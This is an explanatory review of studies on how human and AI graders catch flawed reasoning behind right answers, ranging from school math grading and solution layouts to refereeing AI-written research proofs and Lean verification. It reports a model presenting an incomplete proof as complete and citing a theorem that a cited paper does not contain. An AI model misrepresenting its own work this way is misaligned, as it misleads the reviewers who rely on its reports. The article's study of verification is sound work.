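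A fairer test would show all graders the same error in the class problem, such as 24 ÷ 3 = 9. For half of them, this would be the only error, and it would lead to the wrong answer of 3 students doing homework. For the other half, a second error, 12 + 9 = 20, would bring the answer back to the correct 4. If the second group caught the first error less often, despite the additional mistake in their version, the right answer would be the obvious explanation.

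Even this test couldn't fully establish whether belief bias occurs because people stop checking or because they just become more lenient. The syllogism experiments could compare these explanations because some valid arguments had unbelievable conclusions. In mathematics, a sound solution can't end in a wrong answer, so researchers can't measure how often graders would wrongly reject such a solution.

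Two features of the design probably made the volunteers more alert than ordinary reviewers. First, the volunteers learned from the graded examples that putting steps in the wrong order, or using facts missing from the question, was a serious fault. Without those instructions, a reader might well accept a solution because every line is true. Second, six of the nine solutions each person graded were flawed. In the syllogism research, people accepted far fewer arguments when they expected most to be invalid. Sun and colleagues don't appear to have told the volunteers how many solutions were flawed, but anyone who kept finding faults might have become more suspicious. That would make both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate higher than in ordinary use, where most right answers to school problems are reached through sound reasoning.

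### What the rates would mean for 1,000 right answers

Suppose a model produces 1,000 solutions with right answers, and 200 of them have flawed reasoning. Volunteers with the same error rates as these would sort them as follows:

| | Accepted | Marked down | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sound reasoning** | 665 | 135 | 800 |
| **Flawed reasoning** | 51 | 149 | 200 |
| **Total** | 716 | 284 | 1,000 |

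Of the 716 solutions the graders accepted, 51 (about 7%) are flawed, compared with 20% of all solutions. Of the 284 they marked down, only 149 (about 52%) are flawed, so anyone who treats a low grade as proof of bad reasoning will be wrong nearly half the time. The graders correctly accepted about 83% of the sound solutions, but there are four times as many sound solutions as flawed ones, so the remaining 17% still produce many false alarms.

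The assumed 20% is close to the 18.8% of right answers on MATH that Zheng and colleagues found to have flawed reasoning. On school problems, they found 3.5%. At that rate, 35 of the 1,000 solutions would be flawed, and the volunteers would catch 26 of them, miss 9, and mark down 163 sound solutions. Only about 1% of the accepted solutions would be flawed, but six in seven low grades would go to sound solutions.

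On school problems, the share of right answers reached through faulty reasoning can be much higher than 3.5%. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) reports 3.7% to 19.8% on GSM8K, depending on how the researchers trained the models and chose among their answers. Those models are old, but the range shows that the share depends on the training as well as on the difficulty of the problems.

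Double grading can reduce one kind of error while increasing the other. If two volunteers grade each solution independently and one low grade is enough to reject it, they catch 187 of the 200 flawed solutions but also reject 247 of the 800 sound ones. If rejection requires two low grades, they reject only 23 sound solutions but catch only 111 flawed ones, and about 10% of the accepted solutions are flawed. These figures are optimistic because they assume that the two graders' mistakes are unrelated. If one grader fills in a missing step without noticing, the other is likely to do the same.

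The calculation also applies the volunteers' error rates to a different setting. If only a fifth of solutions were flawed instead of two-thirds, graders would probably become more lenient, raising fewer false alarms and missing more flaws. A 20% share is realistic for MATH problems, but many of the volunteers could not have followed the solutions to those problems at all.

### How models did on the same task

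Sun and colleagues gave the same rubric and examples to several reasoning models. The models were excellent at everything except the flawed solutions with right answers. All six models in the main comparison solved at least 94.7% of the problems and marked down at least 95.8% of the solutions with wrong answers. Their detection rates for flawed solutions with right answers were far more varied, as the table shows with one newer and one older model added:

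| Grader | Flawed solutions with right answers marked down |
|---|---|
| **Claude Fable 5** | 83.4% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 78.9% |
| **Volunteers (school problems only)** | 74.5% |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | 53.7% |
| **GPT-5** | 51.6% |
| **GPT-5.4** | 47.9% |
| **o1** | 25.2% |

The comparison favours the volunteers, because the models also graded the MATH problems, on which they did worse. Detection rates alone also understate how well some models distinguish sound solutions from flawed ones. The models gave full marks to between 90.5% and 96.6% of sound solutions, so their false-alarm rates were at most 9.5%, well below the volunteers' 16.9%.

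On the sensitivity measure from the syllogism research, which accounts for both kinds of error, the volunteers score 1.6 and GPT-5 scores between 1.4 and 1.9, depending on its exact false-alarm rate. GPT-5 may therefore be about as good as the volunteers at telling sound solutions from flawed ones, but much more reluctant to mark anything down. Claude Fable 5 did better on both kinds of error. In the example with 1,000 right answers, it would miss 33 of the 200 flawed solutions and wrongly mark down at most 76 of the sound ones.

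The models caught most of the circular arguments but, like the volunteers, often accepted solutions with missing steps. But they also often accepted shuffled steps, even though they had been given an example of a shuffled solution with a grade of 1. GPT-oss-20B, a smaller open model, caught 94% of the circular arguments, 68% of the missing premises, 41% of the missing steps and 23% of the shuffled solutions. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5 did better than the other models, especially on missing premises and shuffled steps.

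Process reward models had the same weakness, even though they score each step separately. Sun and colleagues tested three of them, along with Jev, a model that scores whole solutions. The four models marked down 41.6% to 67.8% of the flawed solutions with right answers, compared with 69.5% to 93.8% of those with wrong answers. When the flaw was a missing step, they marked down only 18% to 49% of solutions.

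Sun and colleagues suggest two reasons for this. First, a scorer that looks mainly at the current step will find nothing wrong with 24 − 20 = 4, even if no earlier line mentions 20. Second, the training data may be flawed. To avoid paying people to label steps, developers often have a language model continue a partial solution many times, then score the latest step by how often the continuations reach the right answer. A capable model can work around a gap and still reach the right answer, so the step after the gap gets a high score. There is no direct evidence for either explanation yet.

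Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, found a similar pattern on questions that included medicine and finance. They asked ten models to write deliberately faulty explanations for right answers and then judge their own work. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the models averaged 0.58, compared with 0.79 when the answers were wrong too. Scores ranged from about 0 for GPT-5 to 1.00 for GPT-4o, an older model, so general ability doesn't predict success at this task. Some of the low scores may be misleading, however, because the test measures whether a model agrees with itself, without checking that the explanation was really faulty. A model that accidentally wrote a sound explanation and then approved it would lose marks for a correct judgement.

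Sun and colleagues attribute their models' failures to answer confirmation bias, in which a model works out the answer, finds it at the end of the solution, and then overlooks or excuses problems in the steps. GPT-5.4, for example, solved one problem itself, noticed that the steps were scrambled, called this "not ideal" and gave full marks. Written reasoning may not reflect what drives a verdict, so the researchers also intervened on four open models. They took flawed solutions that a model had accepted and added 1 to the final answer, which reversed between 51% and 87% of the verdicts, depending on the model. They then restored the original text and replaced only the model's internal activations at the answer with those the wrong answer had produced. This technique, called patching, reversed between 52% and 86% of the verdicts. The verdicts therefore depend on the answer, but this doesn't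 prove that the right answer had made the models overlook or excuse the flaws, because a wrong answer is a new mistake, and a model can reject a solution for that alone. For example, GPT-oss-20B had accepted a circular simplification of an algebraic expression, and after patching it rejected the solution, citing a wrong coefficient in the final answer.

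## Does the layout of the reasoning change what readers catch?

A clearer layout may help readers catch flaws by making it easier to see where each number came from. Two experiments, mainly with students, tested this on AI-generated solutions and found that presentation can make a large difference, especially to whether readers find the faulty step. But the errors changed the final answer in one study and almost certainly did in the other, so neither measured how often people catch flawed reasoning behind a right answer.

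### Plain text against three interactive layouts

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, tested 125 undergraduates from two American universities. Each student checked ten solutions to school word problems from GSM8K, nine with an error and one without. The students said whether each solution was correct and, if not, which step was wrong. They had no time limit, and each saw only one of four layouts:

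- **Plain text:** ordinary paragraphs
- **Stepped text:** one step at a time, with buttons to go forward and back
- **Program:** lines of simplified computer code, which the reader can run through in order
- **Graph:** boxes for the quantities, joined by lines for the operations

The last three also kept the problem and a summary of its numbers beside the solution, and gave each quantity its own colour.

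| Layout | Correct verdicts | Faulty step named | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Plain text** | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| **Stepped text** | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| **Program** | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| **Graph** | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

Readers scored significantly higher with each of the three interactive layouts than with plain text, both on verdicts and on naming the step that contained the error. Verdict scores did not differ significantly among the three, so the features they share, such as the colours and the summary, may account for much of the gain.

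Zhou and colleagues call the verdict score an error detection rate, but it also counts verdicts on the one sound solution each student saw. A student who marked every solution as wrong would score 90%, which is better than the average for any layout. Depending on how often they accepted the sound solution, plain-text readers caught between 70.6% and 81.7% of the errors, and graph readers caught between 84.0% and 95.1%. These ranges don't overlap, so graph readers did catch more errors. They may also have raised more false alarms, but one sound solution per student is too few to test that well.

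### Missing steps that change the answer

Li, Wang and colleagues created the errors in *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) by having GPT-4 alter one step of a correct solution and carry the consequences through the later steps. The nine types of error included miscalculations, wrong unit conversions, invented facts and missing steps.

In one example from Li and colleagues, Tony goes to a store 4 miles away on three days, walking at 2 miles per hour on Sunday and running at 10 miles per hour on Tuesday and Thursday. The trips take 120, 24 and 24 minutes, an average of 56. To create a missing step, Li and colleagues removed the line that converts Sunday's 2 hours into 120 minutes. The solution then adds 2 + 24 + 24 = 50 and gives an average of 16.6 minutes. A reader can reject that answer without finding the missing step, because no trip took less than 24 minutes.

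Li and colleagues' worked examples cover all nine types of error and all end in a wrong answer, although one sentence in the paper seems to say that they removed the cases in which the answer changed. Their instructions to GPT-4 for calculation errors also require a wrong answer. Any student who solved the problem and compared answers could therefore have rejected the flawed solutions without reading the steps. This would not have been difficult, since all the students had taken a mathematics course beyond high school.

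The 195 volunteers, who caught only about half of the missing steps, were looking for a different kind of gap. Their version of Tony's solution would leave out the conversion line but keep the sum, 120 + 24 + 24 = 168, and the answer, 56.

When Zhou and colleagues compared the layouts for each type of error, the interactive layouts tended to do better on most types, but no difference was significant, including for missing steps. This is weak evidence that layout doesn't matter for missing steps, because each student saw only one and there were about 31 students per layout, if the groups were equal. A comparison that small would usually fail to detect even a true difference of 12 points.

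Li and colleagues' tests on language models suggest that errors are easy to detect when steps of this kind are missing, but that the type of error is hard to identify. GPT-4 detected errors in 93.5% of solutions with missing steps, compared with 68.1% of those with calculation errors. But missing steps were the hardest type of error for the models to identify. Removing the step had left a false line in the solution, and a model could flag that line without detecting that a step was missing.

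A demonstration on the web page for *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2026) suggests how layout might also help readers catch flaws in the reasoning behind a right answer. The problem asks for the area of a bathroom that is 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long. The stepped version calculates the width as 60 inches, converts this to 5 feet, and then multiplies 5 feet by 10 feet to get 50 square feet. The answer is right, but the step that works out the 10 feet is missing, presumably because someone shortened the example to fit the page. The graph version has a separate branch for the length, from 120 inches to 10 feet. Without that branch, nothing would lead to the 10, and a reader would probably notice.

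Graphs would not help with every flaw. If a solution has its steps in the wrong order, a graph may hide the problem by connecting the quantities correctly. A model that turns text into a graph might also fill in a branch that the text left out. Showing the volunteers' flawed solutions as text to some readers and as graphs to others would test this.

### Better accuracy in no more time

The graph readers were the fastest and the most accurate. Their speed advantage may be due to chance, because no two layouts differed significantly in speed and the times varied widely, with standard deviations of roughly 40 seconds. Zhou and colleagues do report a significant difference in speed across all four layouts, but they give the same test statistic, 13.12, for verdicts, for naming the step and for time. Three different sets of data would almost never produce the same value, so this is probably a copying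 error.

Even if the time saving isn't real, the extra accuracy evidently did not slow readers down. People spend some of their time on a solution looking back at the problem and working out which number is which. A good layout reduces that work without reducing checking. Time also depends on the task, since Sun and colleagues found that people spent less time grading solutions than solving problems. The plain-text readers spent the most time per solution but caught the fewest errors, so time alone is an unreliable measure of care.

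Hurrying may still make readers miss errors. The times are averages for each layout, and among people using the same layout, the slower readers may well have caught more.

### Six formats from the same model

In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) had GPT-5 solve arithmetic problems, factual questions and logic puzzles, writing out its reasoning for each in six formats. They kept only the problems it got right in all six, and put one false calculation or premise into some of the solutions. Fifty people, recruited through announcements in university classes, each checked one problem in all six formats, in random order. About half of the versions each person saw contained an error.

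Lim and colleagues don't say outright whether these errors changed the final answer, but the errors almost certainly did. They asked readers who had named a faulty step whether the error affected the answer, and treated "yes" as the correct response. Readers said yes in 148 of 153 cases. Readers could easily notice the change by comparing the answer with those in the other versions of the same problem.

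| Format | Errors noticed | Faulty step located | False alarms | Votes for most helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Direct answer** | 25 of 26 | 15 of 25 (60.0%) | 3 of 24 (12.5%) | 3 |
| **Plain steps** | 22 of 24 | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 2 of 26 (7.7%) | 11 |
| **Several solutions and a majority vote** | 43 of 46 | 30 of 41 (73.2%) | 13 of 104 (12.5%) | 0 |
| **Plan, then solution** | 23 of 24 | 12 of 21 (57.1%) | 5 of 26 (19.2%) | 13 |
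| **Series of smaller questions** | 24 of 26 | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 5 of 24 (20.8%) | 11 |
| **General template, then solution** | 26 of 27 | 12 of 23 (52.2%) | 4 of 23 (17.4%) | 7 |

Readers noticed at least 91.7% of the errors in every format. These figures are slightly high because they include readers who answered "I cannot determine". The false-alarm figures also include those readers, but the figures for locating errors leave them out. Readers located the error in 88% of all flawed solutions with plain steps and 44% of all those with a template.

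Readers' success at locating the error varied far more across formats than their success at detecting one. By Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, a gap at least as large as that between 21 of 22 and 12 of 23 would arise by chance about twice in a thousand comparisons. That calculation ignores that the same people judged several formats, but the difference is probably real.

One likely reason is that a plan or template describes the method before the solution carries it out, so readers have two places to look for the same error. Readers also disagreed about which steps mattered. On a separate problem, Lim and colleagues asked which step led most directly to the answer. Agreement was 0.30 for plain steps but only 0.11 for the template format, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This disagreement could be a serious weakness when the answer is right and the reader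 has to judge whether a false line matters to it.

Readers who found the faulty step did not always understand the error. They found the step 109 times but, in only 43 of those cases, chose the type of error that Lim and colleagues had recorded. Some of the other choices may have been defensible, since a false premise can look like a miscalculation.

### Preference and performance

Readers found 57.1% of the errors when the reasoning was laid out as a plan followed by a solution, one of the worst formats for locating errors, and 95.5% when it was laid out as plain steps. Surprisingly, they liked the two formats about equally. The plan format was the most popular of all, but it received only two more votes than plain steps. People's opinions of a format are therefore a poor substitute for testing it.

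Lim and colleagues see a similar mismatch in the format with smaller questions. Readers voted it the best for locating errors and for evaluating a solution critically, but it had the highest false-alarm rate. This evidence is much weaker, because the difference between 5 of 24 and 2 of 26 would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. Readers also located 19 of 21 errors in this format, so they had good reason to favor it for locating errors.

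In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, students' ratings of the layouts mostly matched how accurately they judged the reasoning. Students who used the graph gave the highest ratings for understanding and satisfaction, and also made the most accurate judgements. However, each student saw only one layout, so none of them compared the layouts directly.

In *Seeing the Reasoning* (2026), people checked factual claims with AI advice. Changing how the reasoning appeared, for example showing it after a delay or only on request, had no significant effect. Correct reasoning and expressions of certainty made people trust the advice more and follow it more often. Both outcomes measure trust, though, and a layout could help readers find errors without changing how much they trust the AI on average.

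### Why plain steps came last in one study and first in the other

Zhou and colleagues found that plain text was the worst layout, while Lim and colleagues found that plain steps were the best format. The results are compatible because the studies changed different things. Zhou and colleagues kept the reasoning the same and made it easier to follow. Lim and colleagues had the model write different reasoning, often with a plan or template that gave readers more to check. Lim and colleagues' plain format also numbered its steps, so it already had some of the structure that Zhou and colleagues' plain text lacked.

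It may therefore make sense to write the steps of a solution simply and show how they connect. But both studies used short problems, with four to seven steps in one and about four on average in the other. A graph with six boxes is easy to take in, but one with several hundred might be harder to read than the text. Most of the readers were also students who could have solved the problems themselves. When reviewers can't do that, or when the answer is right and so doesn't alert them to an error, they depend much more on following the argument. Layout might then matter more than it did in these studies, but neither tested this.

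## Faulty proofs of true theorems: students, mathematicians and referees of AI proofs

A proof also has a final answer, which is the theorem it sets out to prove. A faulty proof of a true theorem is therefore a flawed-but-correct solution. Comparing answers cannot expose the flaw, so a reader can find it only by checking the steps. The reader also sees the theorem before the proof and often already believes it.

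### Eight undergraduates and a theorem about 3

In *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, Selden and Selden (2003) gave eight undergraduates four short arguments written by other students. The undergraduates were studying mathematics or preparing to teach it in secondary schools. Each argument was meant to prove that if n² is a multiple of 3, then so is n. The theorem is true, but only one of the arguments proves it.

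One of the other three goes roughly like this. Suppose n² is a multiple of 3, so n² = 3x for some whole number x. Then n × n = 3x. Therefore 3 divides n.

Every line is true, but the last one doesn't follow from the one before, and it is what needed proving. The same step fails if 3 is replaced with 4. If n is 6, then n² = 36 = 4 × 9, but 4 does not divide 6. A real proof has to use some fact about 3 that doesn't hold for 4. For example, any number that is not a multiple of 3 has the form 3k + 1 or 3k + 2. The squares of these are 3(3k² + 2k) + 1 and 3(3k² + 4k + 1) + 1. Both leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, so n² can be a multiple of 3 only if n is.

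At first the students did no better than chance, according to the summary in Weber (2008), *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?* If that means half their verdicts on the four arguments were right, they caught between one-third and two-thirds of the three faulty ones, depending on how often they accepted the sound one. A student who rejected all four without reading them would have scored 75%.

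The students' verdicts improved when the interviewer's questions made them reconsider the arguments. They could probably have found some of the flaws the first time by checking more closely. But suspicion may also have helped. An interviewer who keeps asking about an argument hints that something is wrong with it, and because three of the four arguments were faulty, a student who simply became more inclined to reject them would have scored better.

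Selden and Selden concluded that the students tended to focus on surface features. Some objected to errors in a part of one argument that didn't affect whether the argument proved the theorem. The argument was faulty for other reasons, so a tally of verdicts would still count these students as having detected a faulty proof.

Alcock and Weber found the same problem in 2005, when they gave thirteen mathematics students a faulty proof that √n tends to infinity as n increases. The proof showed that each square root is larger than the last and concluded that they grow without limit. But a sequence can keep increasing without ever passing a fixed value, as 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, ... never passes 1. Weber reports that six of the thirteen students (46%) rejected the proof, but only two (15%) did so for a legitimate mathematical reason.

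Both faulty proofs leave out what Weber calls a warrant, the general principle that would justify the step from one line to the next. The reader has to work out the warrant and then ask whether it is true. The warrant "every increasing sequence tends to infinity" is false, but it is never written down, so a reader who checks the lines one at a time will not come across it. The police-dog syllogism has the same kind of flaw.

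Teachers also have trouble judging proofs. Weber cites interviews that Knuth held with 16 highly qualified high-school teachers, many of whom accepted flawed arguments as proofs. Martin and Harel found that trainee primary teachers often judged arguments by their form, accepting faulty ones in the traditional two-column layout and rejecting sound ones written as paragraphs.

### How mathematicians check

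Weber gave the same four arguments to eight mathematicians, all active researchers and experienced referees, though none specialised in number theory. He told them that students on an introductory course had written the arguments, and asked them to think aloud. They took between five and twenty minutes over all four, and six finished in under ten, an average of less than two and a half minutes per argument. Weber presents them as able to do what the undergraduates could not.

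The eight mathematicians then read up to four harder arguments at an advanced undergraduate level, which Weber described as something a mathematician might submit to an expository journal. Three were valid, and Weber had written the fourth to be deliberately invalid. After 45 minutes, five of the mathematicians had looked at only two arguments, and only two had seen all four. Even professionals slowed down considerably when the material was less familiar and the steps were less obvious.

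The mathematicians sometimes constructed a small proof of their own to fill in a step. At other times they reasoned informally or tried the step on particular numbers. A single example can quickly disprove a general claim, as n = 6 does in the argument about divisibility, though it can't prove one.

### When is a gap a flaw?

Selden and Selden believed that mathematicians rarely disagree for long about whether a proof is valid. In their experience, two mathematicians who disagree go through the argument together, filling in detail until they either accept the expanded version or find a mistake that nobody can fix. They did not test this impression.

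Inglis, Mejia-Ramos, Weber and Alcock did test it, in 2013, by asking 109 research mathematicians to judge one elementary proof that the integral of 1/x is ln x + c. The proof starts from the rule for other powers of x,

∫xᵏ dx = (xᵏ⁺¹ − 1)/(k + 1) + c

which holds for every k except −1. It then lets k approach −1. The function inside the integral approaches 1/x, the right-hand side approaches ln x + c, and the theorem seems to follow. The theorem is true and so is the limit on the right. But the proof takes for granted that the limit of the integrals is the integral of the limit, which is not always so and needs an argument.

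About a quarter of the mathematicians accepted the proof. Applied mathematicians accepted it more often than pure mathematicians. The researchers showed those who had accepted it a reason that others had given for rejecting it, and most did not change their verdict. If they had merely overlooked the gap, many should have changed their minds when it was pointed out. A few may have been stubborn, but more likely they thought the proof could leave out that step.

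Two members of the team had also recorded the eye movements of mathematicians and undergraduates as they read short proofs. The undergraduates spent a larger share of their time on surface features. The mathematicians moved back and forth between neighbouring lines more often, as a reader would when looking for a missing warrant. Despite their careful reading, even the mathematicians sometimes disagreed about whether a short proof was valid.

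The faulty argument about divisibility shows how this can happen. By Euclid's lemma, a prime number that divides a product of two whole numbers divides at least one of them. Since 3 is prime, "3 divides n × n, so 3 divides n" applies the lemma correctly without citing it. Nobody would object to this in a research paper, but a student who writes it in an introductory course on proof has skipped the only step worth showing. Weber's mathematicians likewise checked a proof differently depending on whether they thought a student or a colleague had written it.

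A grader who accepts a proof with a gap may have missed the gap, or may have noticed it and filled it in. The verdict alone doesn't show which happened, as with the volunteers and the missing steps in school solutions. Pointing out the gap and asking the grader again, as in the 2013 survey, helps to distinguish the two. Graders' standards can differ much less over a line that is simply false, like 6 × 7 = 44.

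### OpenAI withdraws a verdict

Language models now write proofs that only specialists can check. The First Proof project tests models on problems that mathematicians have solved in their own research but not yet published, so the models cannot look up the answers. Eleven mathematicians set the first ten problems in February 2026.

OpenAI posted its attempts at all ten on 14 February. Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, believed six had a high chance of being correct, and that mathematicians soon pointed to possible holes in at least one. Six days later, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) lowered the number to at least five. OpenAI had first thought its attempt at problem 2 was likely correct, but changed its mind after reading the organisers' commentary and further analysis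 by outside mathematicians. It didn't explain the error, so it is unclear whether the attempt was a faulty proof of a true statement or an attempt to prove a false one.

OpenAI's reviewers had an obvious stake in the answer, but they were capable, had access to outside experts, and had spent about a week on the problems. The organisers had trouble too. Moskowitz reports in *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* that they had arranged an online discussion but no formal grading, and that they found some solutions nearly impossible to vet.

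### Thirty referees in June

For the second batch, the organisers ran the AI systems themselves and recruited 30 mathematicians to grade the results, three for each problem. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) calls it the first test to combine research-level problems, no answers in the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, describe the procedure. Four systems produced 39 solutions of up to twelve pages each. Two or three specialists graded each solution without knowing which system had written it, giving most weight to correctness. They evidently had the human proofs to compare, since their reports refer to them. An editorial board then turned the reports into one verdict per solution:

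| Verdict | Meaning | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| **Essentially flawless** | Any remaining disagreement is about style | 5 |
| **Minor revisions** | A few errors that are easy to correct, or poor citations | 12 |
| **Major revisions** | A flaw that would take significant work to repair | 3 |
| **Reject** | A strategy that nobody can clearly salvage | 19 |

The first two verdicts counted as passes. Some referees were unsure where to draw the line between minor and major revisions, so the organisers gave them a rule for solutions with a mathematical error or gap. Such a solution needed minor revisions if the referee would trust a competent specialist to repair it without anyone reviewing the repair, and major revisions otherwise. A correct and comprehensible solution could not be rated below minor revisions, however bad its writing or citations.

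A solution could therefore pass with a real error in it. This standard is much more lenient than the one Guo and colleagues applied to competition problems. The organisers' rule is close to journal practice and more useful than asking whether the proof is perfect, but it depends on predicting someone else's repair. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* calls the threshold somewhat murky and gives the best system's score as six or seven out of ten, though it was six by the editors' verdicts.

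### What the referees caught

At least two of the 22 failed solutions were attempts to prove the opposite of the truth. Many of the others had true conclusions, so the referees had to find errors in the reasoning.

Problem 5, for instance, asks whether an equation with random disturbances can have more than one stable pattern of long-run behaviour. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro correctly answered that it can't, and gave a proof that it presented as complete. The proof needs a certain property to hold from every starting point, but the theorem it relies on guarantees the property only from almost every starting point. The proof therefore doesn't rule out a second pattern on the remaining starting points, which together have probability zero. All three referees rejected the solution. Abouzaid and colleagues think a non-expert would have found the error hard to isolate.

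On problem 4, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro attributed a theorem to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, the mathematician who had set the problem. The theorem was essentially the one the model had to prove, so the rest of the proof was trivial. All three referees noticed that Guth's paper contains no such theorem. A reader who trusted the citation would have found nothing wrong, because every step followed.

The referees also noticed that the solutions tended to explain routine steps in meticulous detail and skim over the hardest ones, sometimes just appealing to "standard arguments". This makes checking hard for a reviewer short of time, because most of the pages are sound and look careful, while the step most likely to fail may take up a single sentence.

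Some correct proofs were also hard to read. One referee of a correct solution to problem 6 found its technical arguments so tangled and unmotivated that they were difficult to check line by line. Moskowitz reports that some correct solutions could take a mathematician hours to decipher.

### Hours and disagreements

The referees met at Harvard for two days. If each worked eight hours a day, together they spent 480 hours on 78 to 117 reports, or about four to six hours per report. Scientific American compares the two days with the half a year or more that peer review of a proof usually takes, although the paper presumably sits unread for much of that time.

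ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's ten solutions cost $117 to produce. Specialists spent an estimated 120 hours refereeing them, about a quarter of the total refereeing time. Abouzaid told Moskowitz that one of the main findings was how hard the solutions were to check.

The referees did not always agree. On one solution to problem 1, one referee asked for minor revisions and the other called it essentially flawless, but both thought the mathematics was correct. They disagreed more substantially over a solution to problem 8, which claimed that a key fact was already in the literature but cited one source that proved only a special case and another that was irrelevant. The referees thought the fact was probably true but would take substantial work to prove. They spent a long time on it, came up with some ideas for a proof, and debated whether to reject the solution or ask for major revisions.

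In both cases, the referees agreed on what the solution contained and whether it should pass, but they disagreed about how much its shortcomings mattered, as the mathematicians in the 2013 survey did. The second case also resembles the joint checking that Selden and Selden described, except that the referees could not complete the missing step in the time they had.

These results don't give a detection rate, because nobody had planted known errors in the solutions. If every referee of a solution had missed the same error, the solution would still appear in the table as a pass. The referees also worked at the same meeting and could ask each other mathematical questions for clarification. They were told to reach their own judgements, but their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had worked separately.

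### Mistakes in eleven papers

Errors can survive checking in proofs whose conclusions seem right. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, built a program called OSVerify to find them. One AI agent checks a proof in pieces and proposes possible errors, and a second judges whether each one is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof. They tested OSVerify on eleven OpenAI preprints, and in every one it found mistakes that OpenAI's internal models had missed. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, writes that experts confirmed the mistakes and that the main conclusions survived revision.

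These results suggest that a paper can reach a true conclusion and still contain a mistake that matters to its proof. They do not show how many of the mistakes human referees would have caught. The two accounts are also not independent, because Liu helped to develop OSVerify, and the eleven papers are not a random sample, because each claimed progress on a central problem.

Repeating the same kind of check may not help much if every round tends to miss the same errors. Liu and two colleagues used three AI systems to check an early draft of their own AI-assisted proof of a conjecture in number theory. Twelve rounds of checks found no error, but OSVerify then found one that affected three places in the draft.

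The number of proofs is growing as well. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, about half of them unverified. Liu reports that within days, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error and revised another fourteen. If referees worked at the pace of the First Proof meeting, two reports on each manuscript would take 6,000 to 9,000 hours.

Referees might work faster if they had specific errors to check. Nie and colleagues had one model judge solutions to First Proof problems, and measured how well it separated good from bad on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.68 when it judged whole solutions and 0.90 when it judged proposed errors. People may also find it easier to confirm an error than to discover one, though the experiment did not test them. They would still have to check that the proposed error was really in the proof.

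### A reversed condition that was never there

In August 2026, a human audit seemed to have found an error in one of ten results that OpenAI had just published. The result concerns games in which a referee questions two players who share quantum entanglement but cannot communicate. If they play many rounds at once, their chance of winning all of them falls exponentially. The theorem is true, but the audit claimed that the printed proof had a condition the wrong way round.

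The condition requires that, once the players have won every round in a set D, their average chance of losing one of the other rounds exceeds some number δ. In an argument of this kind, there must then be another round that they lose with probability above δ. Adding this round to D multiplies their chance of winning everything in D by less than 1 − δ, and repeating the step shrinks that chance quickly. If the condition were about winning instead of losing, adding a round might hardly reduce the chance, and the step would fail.

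The printed condition was right. OpenAI's manuscript writes winning round i as Wᵢ and losing it as the same symbol with a bar on top. The software that extracted the text from the PDF dropped the bar, so the auditors read "losing" as "winning". Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), who contributed to the original audit, explain the mistake in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* and confirm that they have withdrawn the claim. They now know of no mathematical error in that proof.

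This false alarm was unusual because the reasoning behind it was sound. The altered formula was wrong, and one could have given a counterexample to it. More expertise would not have helped much, since an expert would also have rejected the formula. Checking the typeset page would have resolved the question.

Sienicki and Sienicki examined 18 reports on the ten results and found no surviving confirmed error in any main result. The reports vary in depth, and some results have only one. Chapter 8, which proves a sharp bound on the volume of certain convex shapes, has two. Neither identifies an error, but one recommends minor revisions and the other recommends major ones because several steps are too compressed to check independently.

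Sienicki and Sienicki classify problems in such cases as confirmed errors, unresolved gaps (a necessary step lacks adequate justification) or expository omissions (a reader can recover the missing step without changing the claim). They use a separate label for steps that nobody has checked deeply enough to judge, including the disputed parts of Chapter 8. Studies that sort proofs only into valid and invalid can't record these distinctions.

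### What a proof checker settles

OpenAI also published a version of each of the ten results in Lean, a language for writing mathematics precisely enough for a computer to check. A small program called the kernel checks that each step of the formal proof follows from Lean's rules, the stated axioms and results already proved. It checks every step, however believable the conclusion looks, and cannot fill in gaps. The faulty argument about n² would fail at its last line unless the author supplied Euclid's lemma or some other justification.

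An author can undermine the guarantee by marking an unproved step with the word "sorry", which lets Lean continue as if the step were proved, or by adding the desired result as a new axiom. Both are easy to search for. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), a technology company's account of the release, reports that the ten main files contain neither and rely only on the three standard axioms of Lean's mathematical library.

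Lean does not check whether the formal statement means what the author intended. Suppose someone formalising the theorem about 3 accidentally writes its converse, that if n is a multiple of 3, then so is n². Lean will accept a short proof of this, because it is also true. The kernel has no record of which theorem the author meant, so a person has to read the statement and notice that it is reversed.

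Real mistranslations can be harder to see. In Lean's natural numbers, for example, 3 − 5 equals 0, so a formula that looks right may mean something unexpected. The reader also has to check each term's definition, since a statement can look correct but be about the wrong objects. Liu reports a dispute of this kind over OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The proof comes with about 230,000 lines of Lean, and critics question whether its formal statement accurately expresses the informal one.

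Even so, checking statements is far less work than checking proofs. noze points out that a reader of OpenAI's ten results can compare twelve formal statements with the published theorems, whereas a conventional referee would have to read 249 pages.

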